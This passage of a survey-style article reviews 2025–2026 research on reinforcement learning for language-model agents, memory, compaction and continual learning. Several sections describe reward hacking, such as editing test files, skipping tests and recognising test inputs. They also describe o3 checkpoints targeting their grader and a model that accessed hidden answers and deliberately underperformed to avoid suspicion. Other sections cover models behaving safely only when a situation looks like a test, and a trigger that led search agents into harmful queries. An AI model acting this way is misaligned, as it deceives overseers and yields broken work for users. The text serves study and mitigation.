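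This could explain why ordinary training often seems to improve only reliability, while longer training sometimes achieves more. The models had at most 85 million parameters, though, so the threshold of 35 may not hold for large agents. The game also shows how RL could make an unattended agent worse in unusual situations. For example, a coding agent may call a library function that worked for years but now fails because a new version changed it. If such changes are rare in training, RL may teach the agent to repeat the old call when it should look up the new one.

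## Cheating and weakened refusals after reward training (2025–2026)

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour the developers didn't want. They want software that works, but an automatic check only measures whether its tests pass. Suppose a coding agent has to fix an airline's price calculator, which leaves out the bag fee. For a 350-dollar fare with a 40-dollar bag, the test requires 390 but the program returns 350. The agent can add the missing fee, or it can change 390 to 350 in the test file. Either way the test passes and the agent gets a reward of 1, but editing the test leaves customers with the wrong price. Exploiting the check in this way is called reward hacking, the problem that led DeepSeek to avoid reward models for tasks with a simple check.

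Training can increase cheating that is rare at first. Suppose the agent edits the test in 5% of its attempts and passes undetected in 90% of those, while honest repairs succeed 30% of the time. In a very large GRPO group, 33% of all attempts succeed, so cheating has an average advantage of +1.21 and honest work −0.06, and training makes cheating more likely. If honest repairs succeeded 95% of the time, cheating would have an average advantage of −0.21 and would become less likely. The risk is greatest on tasks that the agent can't yet do properly.

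Locking the test file stops this trick but not others. The agent might mark a difficult test to be skipped, or write a program that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes four flawed environments built to study such shortcuts. Models trained in them learned to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that raised an automatic score, to change a score field they could reach, and to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases the normal performance score held steady or rose as the shortcut spread, so a developer watching that score would have thought the run was successful.

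### Cheating in frontier models

As of July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model on the ReAct harness of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that it cheated by including exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. They also describe a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

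Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined checkpoints of OpenAI's 2025 model o3, which are copies of the model saved during training. The checkpoints came from a run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They reasoned openly about their grader, the automatic process that scores their work, in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal such behaviour. In 39% to 42%, their final action was aimed at the grader. At least 7% of the transcripts must therefore contain such an action with no mention of the grader, and anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed the motive in those cases. On some tests, the checkpoints searched for the grading program or opened it in up to a third of runs.

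Anthropic has looked for the same thing in its models' internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is good evidence that the model was using that representation.

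None of these percentages measures how often a model cheats in ordinary use. A model can reason about its grader and still do the task without cheating, and the released o3 had safety training that the checkpoints lacked.

### Testing whether a model works for its grader

An agent can learn a single trick, such as skipping hard tests, without any general tendency to pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise, because it does exactly what its developers want whenever the grader rewards exactly that. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed:

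1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and training manuals, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of Python code. It writes a similar set about another party, such as users, who prefer the opposite style.
2. One copy of the model under study trains on both sets. Another copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses a given style.

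The styles are matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show an AI model complying, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour. Putting the preferences in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may take them for a test. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 such a prompt, it took the preferences for a test and submitted code in the users' style.

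The second party is there because of a problem in early trials. When the documents described only one party's wishes, models assumed that others shared them. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style required by a fictional EU law, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. With two opposing preferences, the model has to side with someone. Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the other party doesn't, and let $R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$ be the rate with the preferences swapped. The measure is

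$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. The logit makes results comparable even when a style is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three tests, it pointed slightly more to the grader than to users, even for the version trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to that version, which had learned its role least well. The original model also already leaned towards the grader.

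They then tested four checkpoints of o3 with 36 retrained copies of each. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over every other party grew during RL, while preferences among the other parties changed much less. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. An agent has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can then finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

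| Belief about the grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task; OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty; OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents about task completion did little to make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A model that keeps promises for this reason may stop when it thinks nobody is grading. The same pattern appeared in a task where the agent could falsify a report to regulators.

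OpenAI also found that reasoning about such matters increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, but found no such effect. This suggests that verifiable rewards don't always lead to reward-seeking. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL for the tendency to develop, or its training tasks may have encouraged less reasoning about graders.

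### Whether cheating spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence that learning to cheat on tests might also make a model less trustworthy elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite this work among studies in which training on open reward hacking increased misconduct in situations unlike the training tasks. The proposed explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

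One countermeasure from this research is inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt tells the model that the hack is acceptable, so cheating no longer means acting against the developer's wishes. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy because later work found that it can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations.

Cheating doesn't always spread this far. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on a large set of coding environments that they could hack. Some were new and designed to produce as many different hacks as possible, so that the models couldn't rely on memorising a few. The models learned many ways to cheat and a slight tendency to prefer them to honest attempts, but they did not become egregiously misaligned. The results were consistent with models that seek apparent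 success, mostly in tasks similar to those in training, although the paper calls parts of the pattern confusing.

A model that has learned to cheat can become more responsive to its grader's preferences, even if it shows no other misconduct. Højmark and colleagues gave reward-hacking versions of the same two models a choice between two ways of writing a loop. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Loop style has nothing to do with cheating on a test, so the training had changed both models in some more general way, though it changed gpt-oss-120b much more.

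### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers usually try to correct a learned shortcut by training the model on more varied tasks, where the shortcut fails. This may not work here, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well on every task.

A greater variety of environments could even make the problem worse. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 training attempts. With 10 environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts in each, enough to learn skills that work only there, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 100 in each. Either way, it can practice working out what the grader checks in all 100,000 attempts. In the game with the key and the hammer, models needed about 35 groups with a successful example to have a 50% chance of learning a strategy, and skills useful in only one environment may never get that many.

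*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before RL, the more varied the training must be for that reasoning to prevail. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring why some traits become more common during RL. Experiments on several RL pipelines support the framework. It predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This doesn't make reward-seeking inevitable, because variety also benefits other general skills, such as arithmetic, an example given by a commenter on *Physics of RL*. The outcome depends on whether guessing what the grader will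 reward scores higher than doing the task well, and better graders can change that.

Developers may be able to estimate this before a long run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines how common a behaviour is before RL with how much advantage the reward gives it. For the reward itself, it uses

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\sigma_R$$

where $R$ is the average reward, $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards within a group of attempts and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant. Progress stops when the attempts all score the same. With the constant fitted on a single run, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs. The developers used such predictions to suppress unwanted habits, such as rigid templates and needless formatting. Those are easy to see in a model's answers. To make the same kind of forecast for reward-seeking, a developer would first need to know how common it is,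 and Højmark's method requires dozens of retrained copies to find out.

### Search agents with weaker refusals

RL can also weaken earlier safety training even when the tasks are harmless and the model doesn't cheat. In the Oxford-led study *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) started with three Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion. All were open models that already followed instructions and refused harmful requests. The researchers trained them to answer factual questions with a search engine, much as Search-R1 was trained, and rewarded correct answers in the right format.

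The researchers then gave the models harmful requests about subjects such as cybercrime and fake news, and another language model scored how firmly they refused, from 0 to 100%. By this measure, RL did not weaken refusals. Qwen's score rose from 91.8% before RL to 92.5% after it, and Llama's rose from 96.2% to 97.1%. When asked how to launder money, for example, the trained Qwen model refused and searched for the legal consequences instead.

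When a short trigger text made the RL-trained models start a search before they could refuse, they often made a series of harmful searches, each about a different part of the request. The refusal score had not revealed this weakness. Yang and colleagues report that the safety of search queries fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. The trigger also made the original models less safe, but it affected the RL-trained ones more, across every model size and both algorithms tested. Even without the trigger, Llama made harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it could search the web, despite its high refusal score.

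Yang and colleagues explain this as a conflict between two kinds of training. Safety training had taught the models to turn a harmful request into a harmless query. RL rewarded correct answers, and for factual questions a query that closely matches the question tends to find them. When the trigger was used, the models also wrote queries that closely matched harmful requests. As RL went on, their answers to ordinary questions improved while their triggered searches became less safe.

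The researchers also found signs of the conflict in the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity at the start of harmful searches, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. By the end of training, the models' searches lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as before. When the researchers pushed an original model's activity the other way, its queries became safer, so the direction affects behaviour and isn't just a by-product of it. For Qwen, the queries' safety score rose from 36.1 to 64.5.

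### Two ways to restore safety

Yang and colleagues used this direction to change the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, p_q, \qquad p_q = \max(0,\ \hat{h}_q \cdot \hat{d})$$

Here $\hat{h}_q$ is the internal state of a frozen copy of the original model at the start of a search, $\hat{d}$ is the harmful direction, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A search on the harmless side receives no penalty. Although all the training questions were harmless, 9.7% of Qwen's queries and 13.6% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side. Their average projection was about 0.04, so with $\lambda = 16$ the penalty was about 0.64, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

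This penalty restored the safety of the original models with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computing per training step. Using a random direction instead had no effect. The researchers used harmful requests to find the direction but didn't need any for the RL training. Training only on harmful requests, with the penalty and no reward for correct answers, failed because the model stopped searching or produced a meaningless query. Yang and colleagues tested the repair only against the trigger they had used to find the problem. An attacker who knew about the penalty might find a way around it.

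In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents to be useful and safe at the same time. They mixed ordinary questions with harmful requests, rewarding correct answers to the questions and penalizing unsafe answers to the requests. Safe answers to harmful requests received more reward the more helpful they were, so explaining the law or suggesting a legal alternative scored higher than a bare refusal. They also used a language model to judge each search query, adding reward for safe queries and subtracting it for unsafe ones. Otherwise, an agent could make dangerous searches without penalty as long as its final answer was safe.

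SafeSearch cut harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by over 90% across three sets of harmful requests, while keeping accuracy close to that of an agent trained only for usefulness. It needs harmful requests and a reliable judge throughout RL. Yang's method uses harmful requests only before RL, to find the direction, and computes its penalty without a judge. The advantage of SafeSearch is that it trains the model directly on the requests it should handle safely.

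Zhan and colleagues also found more harm in ordinary use than Yang's refusal scores suggest. Without any special trigger, giving a model a search tool raised its rate of harmful answers to as much as twice the rate without the tool, and training only for usefulness raised it to as much as three times that baseline. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Zhan and colleagues counted harmful answers rather than refusals. A model can give a harmful answer even when it starts with a harmless aim. For example, an agent may look up kidnapping cases to explain the law, then repeat operational details from the documents it finds.

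These experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Deployed assistants often have extra filters and safety training after RL, so the 69% fall doesn't predict how they would behave. The conflict could still occur in a model of any size, because rewards for correct answers give no credit for refusing. Developers should therefore repeat safety tests after RL and score every search as well as the final reply.

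### When rewards teach a model to bluff

Even a careful grader can't check some answers. Software can confirm the price if the flight agent finds a fare under 400 dollars, but if the agent reports that no such fare exists, a grader would have to search everywhere to be sure. Rewarding that claim without such a search also rewards agents that gave up early.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this teaches a model to bluff. In one of their experiments, a model has to say whether a short Python program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns $r$ if the example works. If it answers "correct", it earns $b$ without any check. Calling a buggy program correct is therefore a bluff that always pays. If the model's examples work with probability $p$, an honest attempt pays $pr$ on average, and honesty should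 survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Before RL, examples from one of the models worked 73.5% of the time. At that rate, bluffing earns more on average if both answers have the same reward. For honesty to earn more, the reward for an honest answer ($r$) has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff ($b$). No run that started above this threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. This held for two code models, for logic puzzles, and for school mathematics problems where the model could earn a guaranteed reward by saying "I don't know".

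Below the threshold, the outcome depends on how fast the model improves. Training makes bluffs more common, but it also makes honest attempts more accurate, and honesty can recover if accuracy rises soon enough. In logic puzzles with $pr/b = 0.95$, honesty fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In a control experiment, honest attempts earned a random reward with the same average at the start of training, so getting better at them didn't increase the reward. All four of those runs collapsed into bluffing.

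The fuller version of the threshold is $\tilde{p}r/b > 1 + \kappa$, where $\tilde{p}$ is the current success rate, weighted towards cases where the model still gives both answers. The term $\kappa$ comes from correct programs. Rewarding the model for calling these correct also makes it more likely to call buggy programs correct. This effect is strong at first and weakens as the model settles on answers to the easy cases, which explains why some runs above the threshold become less honest before they improve.

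A much larger reward for finding bugs creates the opposite error. When $pr/b$ was 3, the two code models judged correct programs to be correct only 45% and 52% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for honest attempts and cutting it once the model is good at them. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest in three runs at a ratio of 0.92. Models trained at that ratio from the start were at most 47% honest after 160 steps.

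A model that bluffs may still contain the right answer. On the easier puzzles, a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity before RL could still identify the right answer after the model's honesty had dropped sharply. More knowledge wouldn't have fixed this model, because the reward had taught it not to report the answers it had computed.

All the models in these experiments had fewer than four billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately rewarded unproven answers. The basic comparison should carry over to larger models because it depends on rewards and success rates, not model size. The ceiling on $r$ and the odds of recovering below the threshold are less likely to carry over, since they depend on how training a particular model on some cases affects its answers on others. A developer can still measure $p$ before starting RL. For a coding agent that must report whether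 its work is finished, this would show whether the planned reward favours finding the remaining bugs or declaring success.

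## Agents that carry experience from task to task (2025–2026)

Developers usually train an agent on one task at a time, each from a clean start. Once deployed, the same agent may work through dozens of tasks in one session, with messages, notes and files from earlier tasks still present. Early memory systems used fixed rules, or a model that hadn't been trained for this, to decide what to keep. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from these hand-built designs to models that learn to manage memory through reinforcement learning.

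### Rewarding the decision to remember

Mem0's model can add, update or delete a memory, or change nothing, but it hasn't been trained to make that choice. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what goes wrong. A man named Andrew adopts a dog called Buddy and later a second dog called Scout. An ordinary model took the second adoption as a contradiction, deleted Buddy and added Scout, so anyone who then asked how many dogs Andrew has would get the wrong answer.

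Labelling the right choice for every message by hand would be impractical. Yan and colleagues instead rewarded each choice by its consequences:

1. The memory manager, which is the model in training, receives a new fact and the related memories, and picks one of the four operations.
2. Software applies the operation to the memory store.
3. Another model, whose weights stay fixed, answers a question using the updated store.
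4. The manager earns a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the known one, and 0 otherwise.

After training, the manager kept Buddy in the entry and added that Andrew had later adopted Scout. The researchers also trained the answering model to pick out the useful entries from 60 retrieved memories. They used only 152 questions for training. When another language model judged the answers on the LoCoMo conversations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.7 out of 100, compared with 45.7 for Mem0 on the same model.

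Reinforcement learning explains only part of that gain. A copy trained to imitate GPT-5's choices scored 58.8. With Qwen2.5 7B as the base, the two methods performed about the same, with imitation scoring 61.1 and reinforcement learning 61.5. The main advantage of reinforcement learning here is that it doesn't need a stronger model to imitate.

### A summary that the model keeps rewriting

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to read texts far longer than their context window of about 8,000 tokens. At each step, the model reads the question, the next 5,000 tokens of text and its own notes of up to 1,024 tokens. It then writes new notes that replace the old ones. After the last piece of text, it answers from the notes alone.

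A text of 3.5 million tokens requires about 700 rewrites, and a fact dropped in any one of them is lost. If the risk of loss were the same and independent for each rewrite, a fact would need a 99.985% chance of surviving each one to have a 90% chance of surviving them all. Yu and colleagues rewarded correct final answers and gave every rewrite in an attempt the same credit.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model answered 81.3% of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 71.9% on texts of 3.5 million. A Qwen model of the same size, built for a context window of a million tokens, fell from 61.7% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. Without RL, accuracy with the same note-taking procedure still dropped substantially as the texts grew.

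MemAgent has an advantage over a personal assistant because it has the question while it reads. The flight agent has to decide whether to keep a remark about aisle seats months before anyone asks it to book a seat.

### Compaction

An agent's own history can also fill the context window. A coding agent that has read files, run tests and collected error messages for two hundred turns may run out of space before it finishes. Many harnesses then use compaction, in which the model summarises the older history and the harness replaces that history with the summary.

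*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to summarize its work when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in the context window. The summary should cover the goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors and likely next steps. The last two turns stay in the window word for word.

A summary that omits one file path can spoil all the work that follows. To test how much the summarizer matters, Li and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash do the coding and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

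Ordinary RL can fail to improve this skill. It raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 47.3% to 52.5% in a single context window, but with compaction the trained model scored only 48.2%, below the untrained model's 50.5%. Li and colleagues then included compaction in the training and rewarded the summaries along with the actions whenever the task succeeded. The model trained this way scored 56.0%. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, learned to write longer and more detailed summaries during the same kind of training. The method is now part of the training of GLM-5.2, a still larger open model.

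*RECAP* (2026) argues that rewarding the final result teaches good summaries only indirectly, because the effect of one summary depends on many later actions, so its method scores each compaction directly. Li and colleagues had decided against a separate score because hand-written criteria may miss details that later matter. A direct score should speed up learning, but it also gives the model another measure to exploit.

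### Up to 40 tasks in one session

Compaction carries an agent through one long task. At Meta, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, tested what happens when the next task begins in the same session. They took two existing tests and left the tasks and grading unchanged:

- GAIA2 simulates a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. An OpenClaw agent worked through 4 to 20 tasks on the same phone. The conversation, memory, files and any changes to the phone carried over, including the agent's mistakes.
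- SWE-Bench Pro contains real problems from software projects. The agent worked on up to 40 from one project in order. The harness restored the code to the right version before each task but kept the conversation and the agent's own files.

Each model also attempted every task in its own fresh session. For both the shared and separate sessions, the researchers ran each GAIA2 task five times and each coding task three times. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from separate sessions to a shared one. The number before the slash is the change in average success, and the number after it is the change in pass^k, the share of tasks that succeeded in every run.

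| Model | GAIA2, finding information | GAIA2, taking actions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.4 / −1.2 | −3.0 / −6.3 | −0.8 / −4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 / +5.0 | −2.7 / −13.7 | −0.2 / −7.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −5.3 / −16.3 | −6.3 / −8.4 | −6.1 / −10.7 |

The averages for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's fell by 5.9 points across the three settings. Tests of single tasks did not reveal this difference, since all three models had solved between 50.4% and 53.8% of the coding problems in separate sessions.

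Consistency fell in eight of the nine cases, often with little change in the average. If one task succeeds in all three runs and another in only one, the average is 67%. It is still 67% if both succeed in two runs, but then neither task succeeds every time. In GPT-5.4's coding results, the average went from 53.8% to 53.6%, while pass^3 fell from 44.5% to 36.9%. Froger and colleagues give no margins of error for pass^k, so any one of these falls could be noise, but falls in eight of nine cases make a general decline likely.

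### How a shortcut becomes a hidden assumption

All three models did less work per task in a shared session. They wrote 20% to 60% less text, and on GAIA2 the reduction began with the second task, long before the context window filled up. Some of this is sensible, because an agent that knows a project doesn't need to read the same files again. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 opened fewer files on the coding tasks with almost no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its effort further and made broad changes early. It edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in separate sessions.

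On GAIA2, the agents also wrote small programs and kept them. One agent needed to search the user's contacts, which the phone returns ten at a time. It wrote a script that stops after fetching 130 records, with no warning that the list may be incomplete. If the user has 150 contacts and the right person is number 141, the script misses them, and the agent may report that no such contact exists. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the same limit. Opus 4.6 wrote a safer version, which keeps fetching until the number of records matches the total that the contacts app reports.

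Among 1,574 runs that used scripts to fetch records in this way, 77.2% of those with a fixed limit succeeded, compared with 86.7% of those that checked for completeness. The comparison is observational and pools different models and tasks, and an agent that writes careful scripts may be careful in other ways too. Still, the example shows a weakness in saving whatever has worked once. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, stored a program after checking that it had completed its task, and a script that stops at 130 contacts could easily pass such a check.

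Froger and colleagues repeated the coding tests with a context window of a million tokens, which meant the agent lost less to summaries. Sessions grew to about 900,000 tokens, and every model did worse than in separate sessions. GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1. Poor summaries therefore can't be the main cause of the decline. On GAIA2, a window of only 32,000 tokens lowered the models' scores by 2 to 12 points even in separate sessions.

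Agents can also carry over a way to cheat. In a pilot run, a configuration error left the correct solutions in the projects' hidden version history. The agents found them during the early tasks and had a 100% success rate by the third task. No agent exploited the error in separate sessions, because each reset erased what it had found. The researchers excluded this run from their results.

### Seq-RL trains without resets

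Changing the window size only exchanged one problem for another, so Froger and colleagues trained a model inside long sessions. They call the method Sequential RL, or Seq-RL, and applied it to Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, using new tasks in the style of GAIA2:

1. The original model works through a series of tasks until its history exceeds roughly 100,000 tokens. Only about a quarter of these tasks succeed, so the history contains many real mistakes.
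2. The researchers save the conversation, the files and the state of the phone. This starting point stays fixed throughout training.
3. From there, the model makes eight attempts at the next six tasks, with no reset between tasks.
4. Each task earns a reward for its own result and a smaller one for the results of later tasks.
5. Training compares the attempts as in GRPO. Only text that the model wrote during the six tasks counts, including any summaries.

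For every task except the last, the reward is

$$R_i = 0.85\,r_i + 0.15\,\bar{r}_{>i}$$

where $r_i$ is the result of task $i$ and $\bar{r}_{>i}$ is the average result of the tasks after it. Suppose that the agent completes the first task, leaves a reliable contacts script behind and then completes the other five. The first task earns 1. If a script with a fixed limit makes two of the other five fail, the first task earns $0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.6 = 0.94$. (The real $r_i$ also includes some credit for partly correct actions.)

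The model had much more to learn from the same tasks after the long saved history than in fresh sessions. Its average reward rose from 0.232 to 0.443 after the history, but only from 0.537 to 0.555 in fresh sessions.

The table shows how often the trained models solved the SWE-Bench Pro problems. None of this training included coding tasks.

| Training | Separate sessions | Shared session | Gap in points |
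|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | 20.2 |
| Single tasks in fresh sessions | 46.3% | 24.4% | 21.9 |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% | 10.7 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | 6.3 |
| Seq-RL | 48.0% | 42.0% | 6.0 |

Most of the improvement came from practising with a long history, since training on single tasks after such a history worked nearly as well as the full Seq-RL method. The six-task sequences mainly improved efficiency. With Seq-RL, the model wrote 21% to 41% less text than when it was trained on single tasks after a long history. The evidence is weakest for the benefit of the reward for later tasks. Without that reward, the model solved 39.1% of the coding problems in a shared session, and the margin of error overlaps with that of the full method.

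The trained model also checked its work more, spending an average of 2.7 turns per task on running tests in shared coding sessions, compared with about 1.1 for the original. On MemoryArena, the test with linked tasks, its success rate in formal physics rose from 35% to 55%, while ordinary RL on the same training tasks lowered it to 25%.

The model was still inconsistent after Seq-RL, with a pass^3 on coding of 41.0% in separate sessions and 28.8% in a shared one. Froger and colleagues trained only one model, which had started with an unusually large gap, so models such as Opus 4.6 may have less to gain. They also didn't vary the order of the tasks or separate the effects of stale beliefs, poor summaries and reduced effort. Training took about 25,000 GPU-hours, compared with 15,000 for ordinary RL on the same tasks.

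### Is written memory enough?

Seq-RL changes the agent's weights only during training. After that, the agent again learns only through its context window and files. Some researchers think this can be enough, while others expect that agents will have to keep updating their weights as they work.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), host Dwarkesh Patel wrote that it was hard to get language models to do ordinary human-like work because they lacked fundamental abilities, mainly continual learning, the ability to keep improving with experience. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying for RL environments to teach models in advance how to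 use web browsers and Excel, an approach that would have no future if models were close to learning on the job as people do.

The founders of the start-up Engram, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, are trying to build such models. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin argues that the bottleneck is now understanding new and changing contexts rather than raw intelligence. Engram, which has a commercial interest in this view, describes its models on its website as "always training".

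A reply to Patel in the newsletter Interconnects argued that developers only need to keep scaling up existing systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that learning within the context window might be enough. At 30,000 tokens a day, a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of work. The results with a million-token window count against relying on a longer window alone, since the models did worse with more of their history in view. But Seq-RL shows that training can make a model much better at using a long history.

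Facts such as a user's birthday are easier to check, delete and update in written memory than in a model's weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives this as the reason most deployed agents store them outside the weights. When an external store runs out of room, some records drop out or become hard to find, but the others stay intact. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with weights, where new learning directly overwrites old content and is harder to reverse. But knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the context window. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Adaptation of Agentic AI* that better tools and memory can't take an agent past the limits of a fixed model.

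Experiments have not shown any one method to be best. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, mostly on one small model, Qwen3-8B. One of them, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. With GEPA, the model improved quickly on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology. With a method that trains the weights but keeps the model close to its earlier answers, the model finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects in that test.

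The ranking changed when the task was to learn facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia. GEPA learned the most new facts but damaged some old ones. The weight-training method that had done well on the three subjects did more damage, cutting its score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, which also changes the weights, learned new facts with less harm to the old ones but did badly at predicting share prices, where the reward was mostly noise. The paper concludes that instructions alone are insufficient in most settings. That conclusion doesn't extend to every kind of written memory, because GEPA has to fit everything into one set of instructions, while a store such as Zep can keep both an old fact and a new one, with dates.

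*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much current agents learn from written experience. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for most other goods, and the tables are renamed halfway through. The researchers compared each agent's score with its score when it started every question afresh, and divided the difference by the room for improvement. If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15 out of a possible 60, or 25%.

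Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its plain conversation history achieved the best result, 25.4%. The same model with a notepad it maintained itself gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that keeps a written playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% at the highest cost. Agents often stuck to wrong beliefs they formed early, even after feedback. These tasks share a structure worth learning, which may explain why plain history worked well here but badly in the million-token coding sessions. The results show that agents with written memory leave much of their experience unused, but they don't show that updating the weights would make better use of it.

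Written memory is currently the better choice for facts about a person, because they may need correcting or deleting. Changing the weights is easier to justify for habits, such as checking an old script before trusting it. Seq-RL taught a model to check its work more often without further training after release.

The choice also affects safety testing. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, argues that current regulation assumes a clear boundary between training and release, which continual learning would remove. If an agent's weights keep changing, the model in use is no longer the one that evaluators tested. Written memory leaves the tested weights unchanged but can still change what the agent does, as the contacts script shows.

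## Behaviour that worsens as experience accumulates (2025–2026)

An agent that learns after release can become less safe even if nobody attacks it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution. They study self-evolving agents, which change themselves from experience, and divide such an agent $\theta$ into four parts that can change: the model's weights, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the order of steps in which the agent does a task). After task $i$, the agent becomes

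$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

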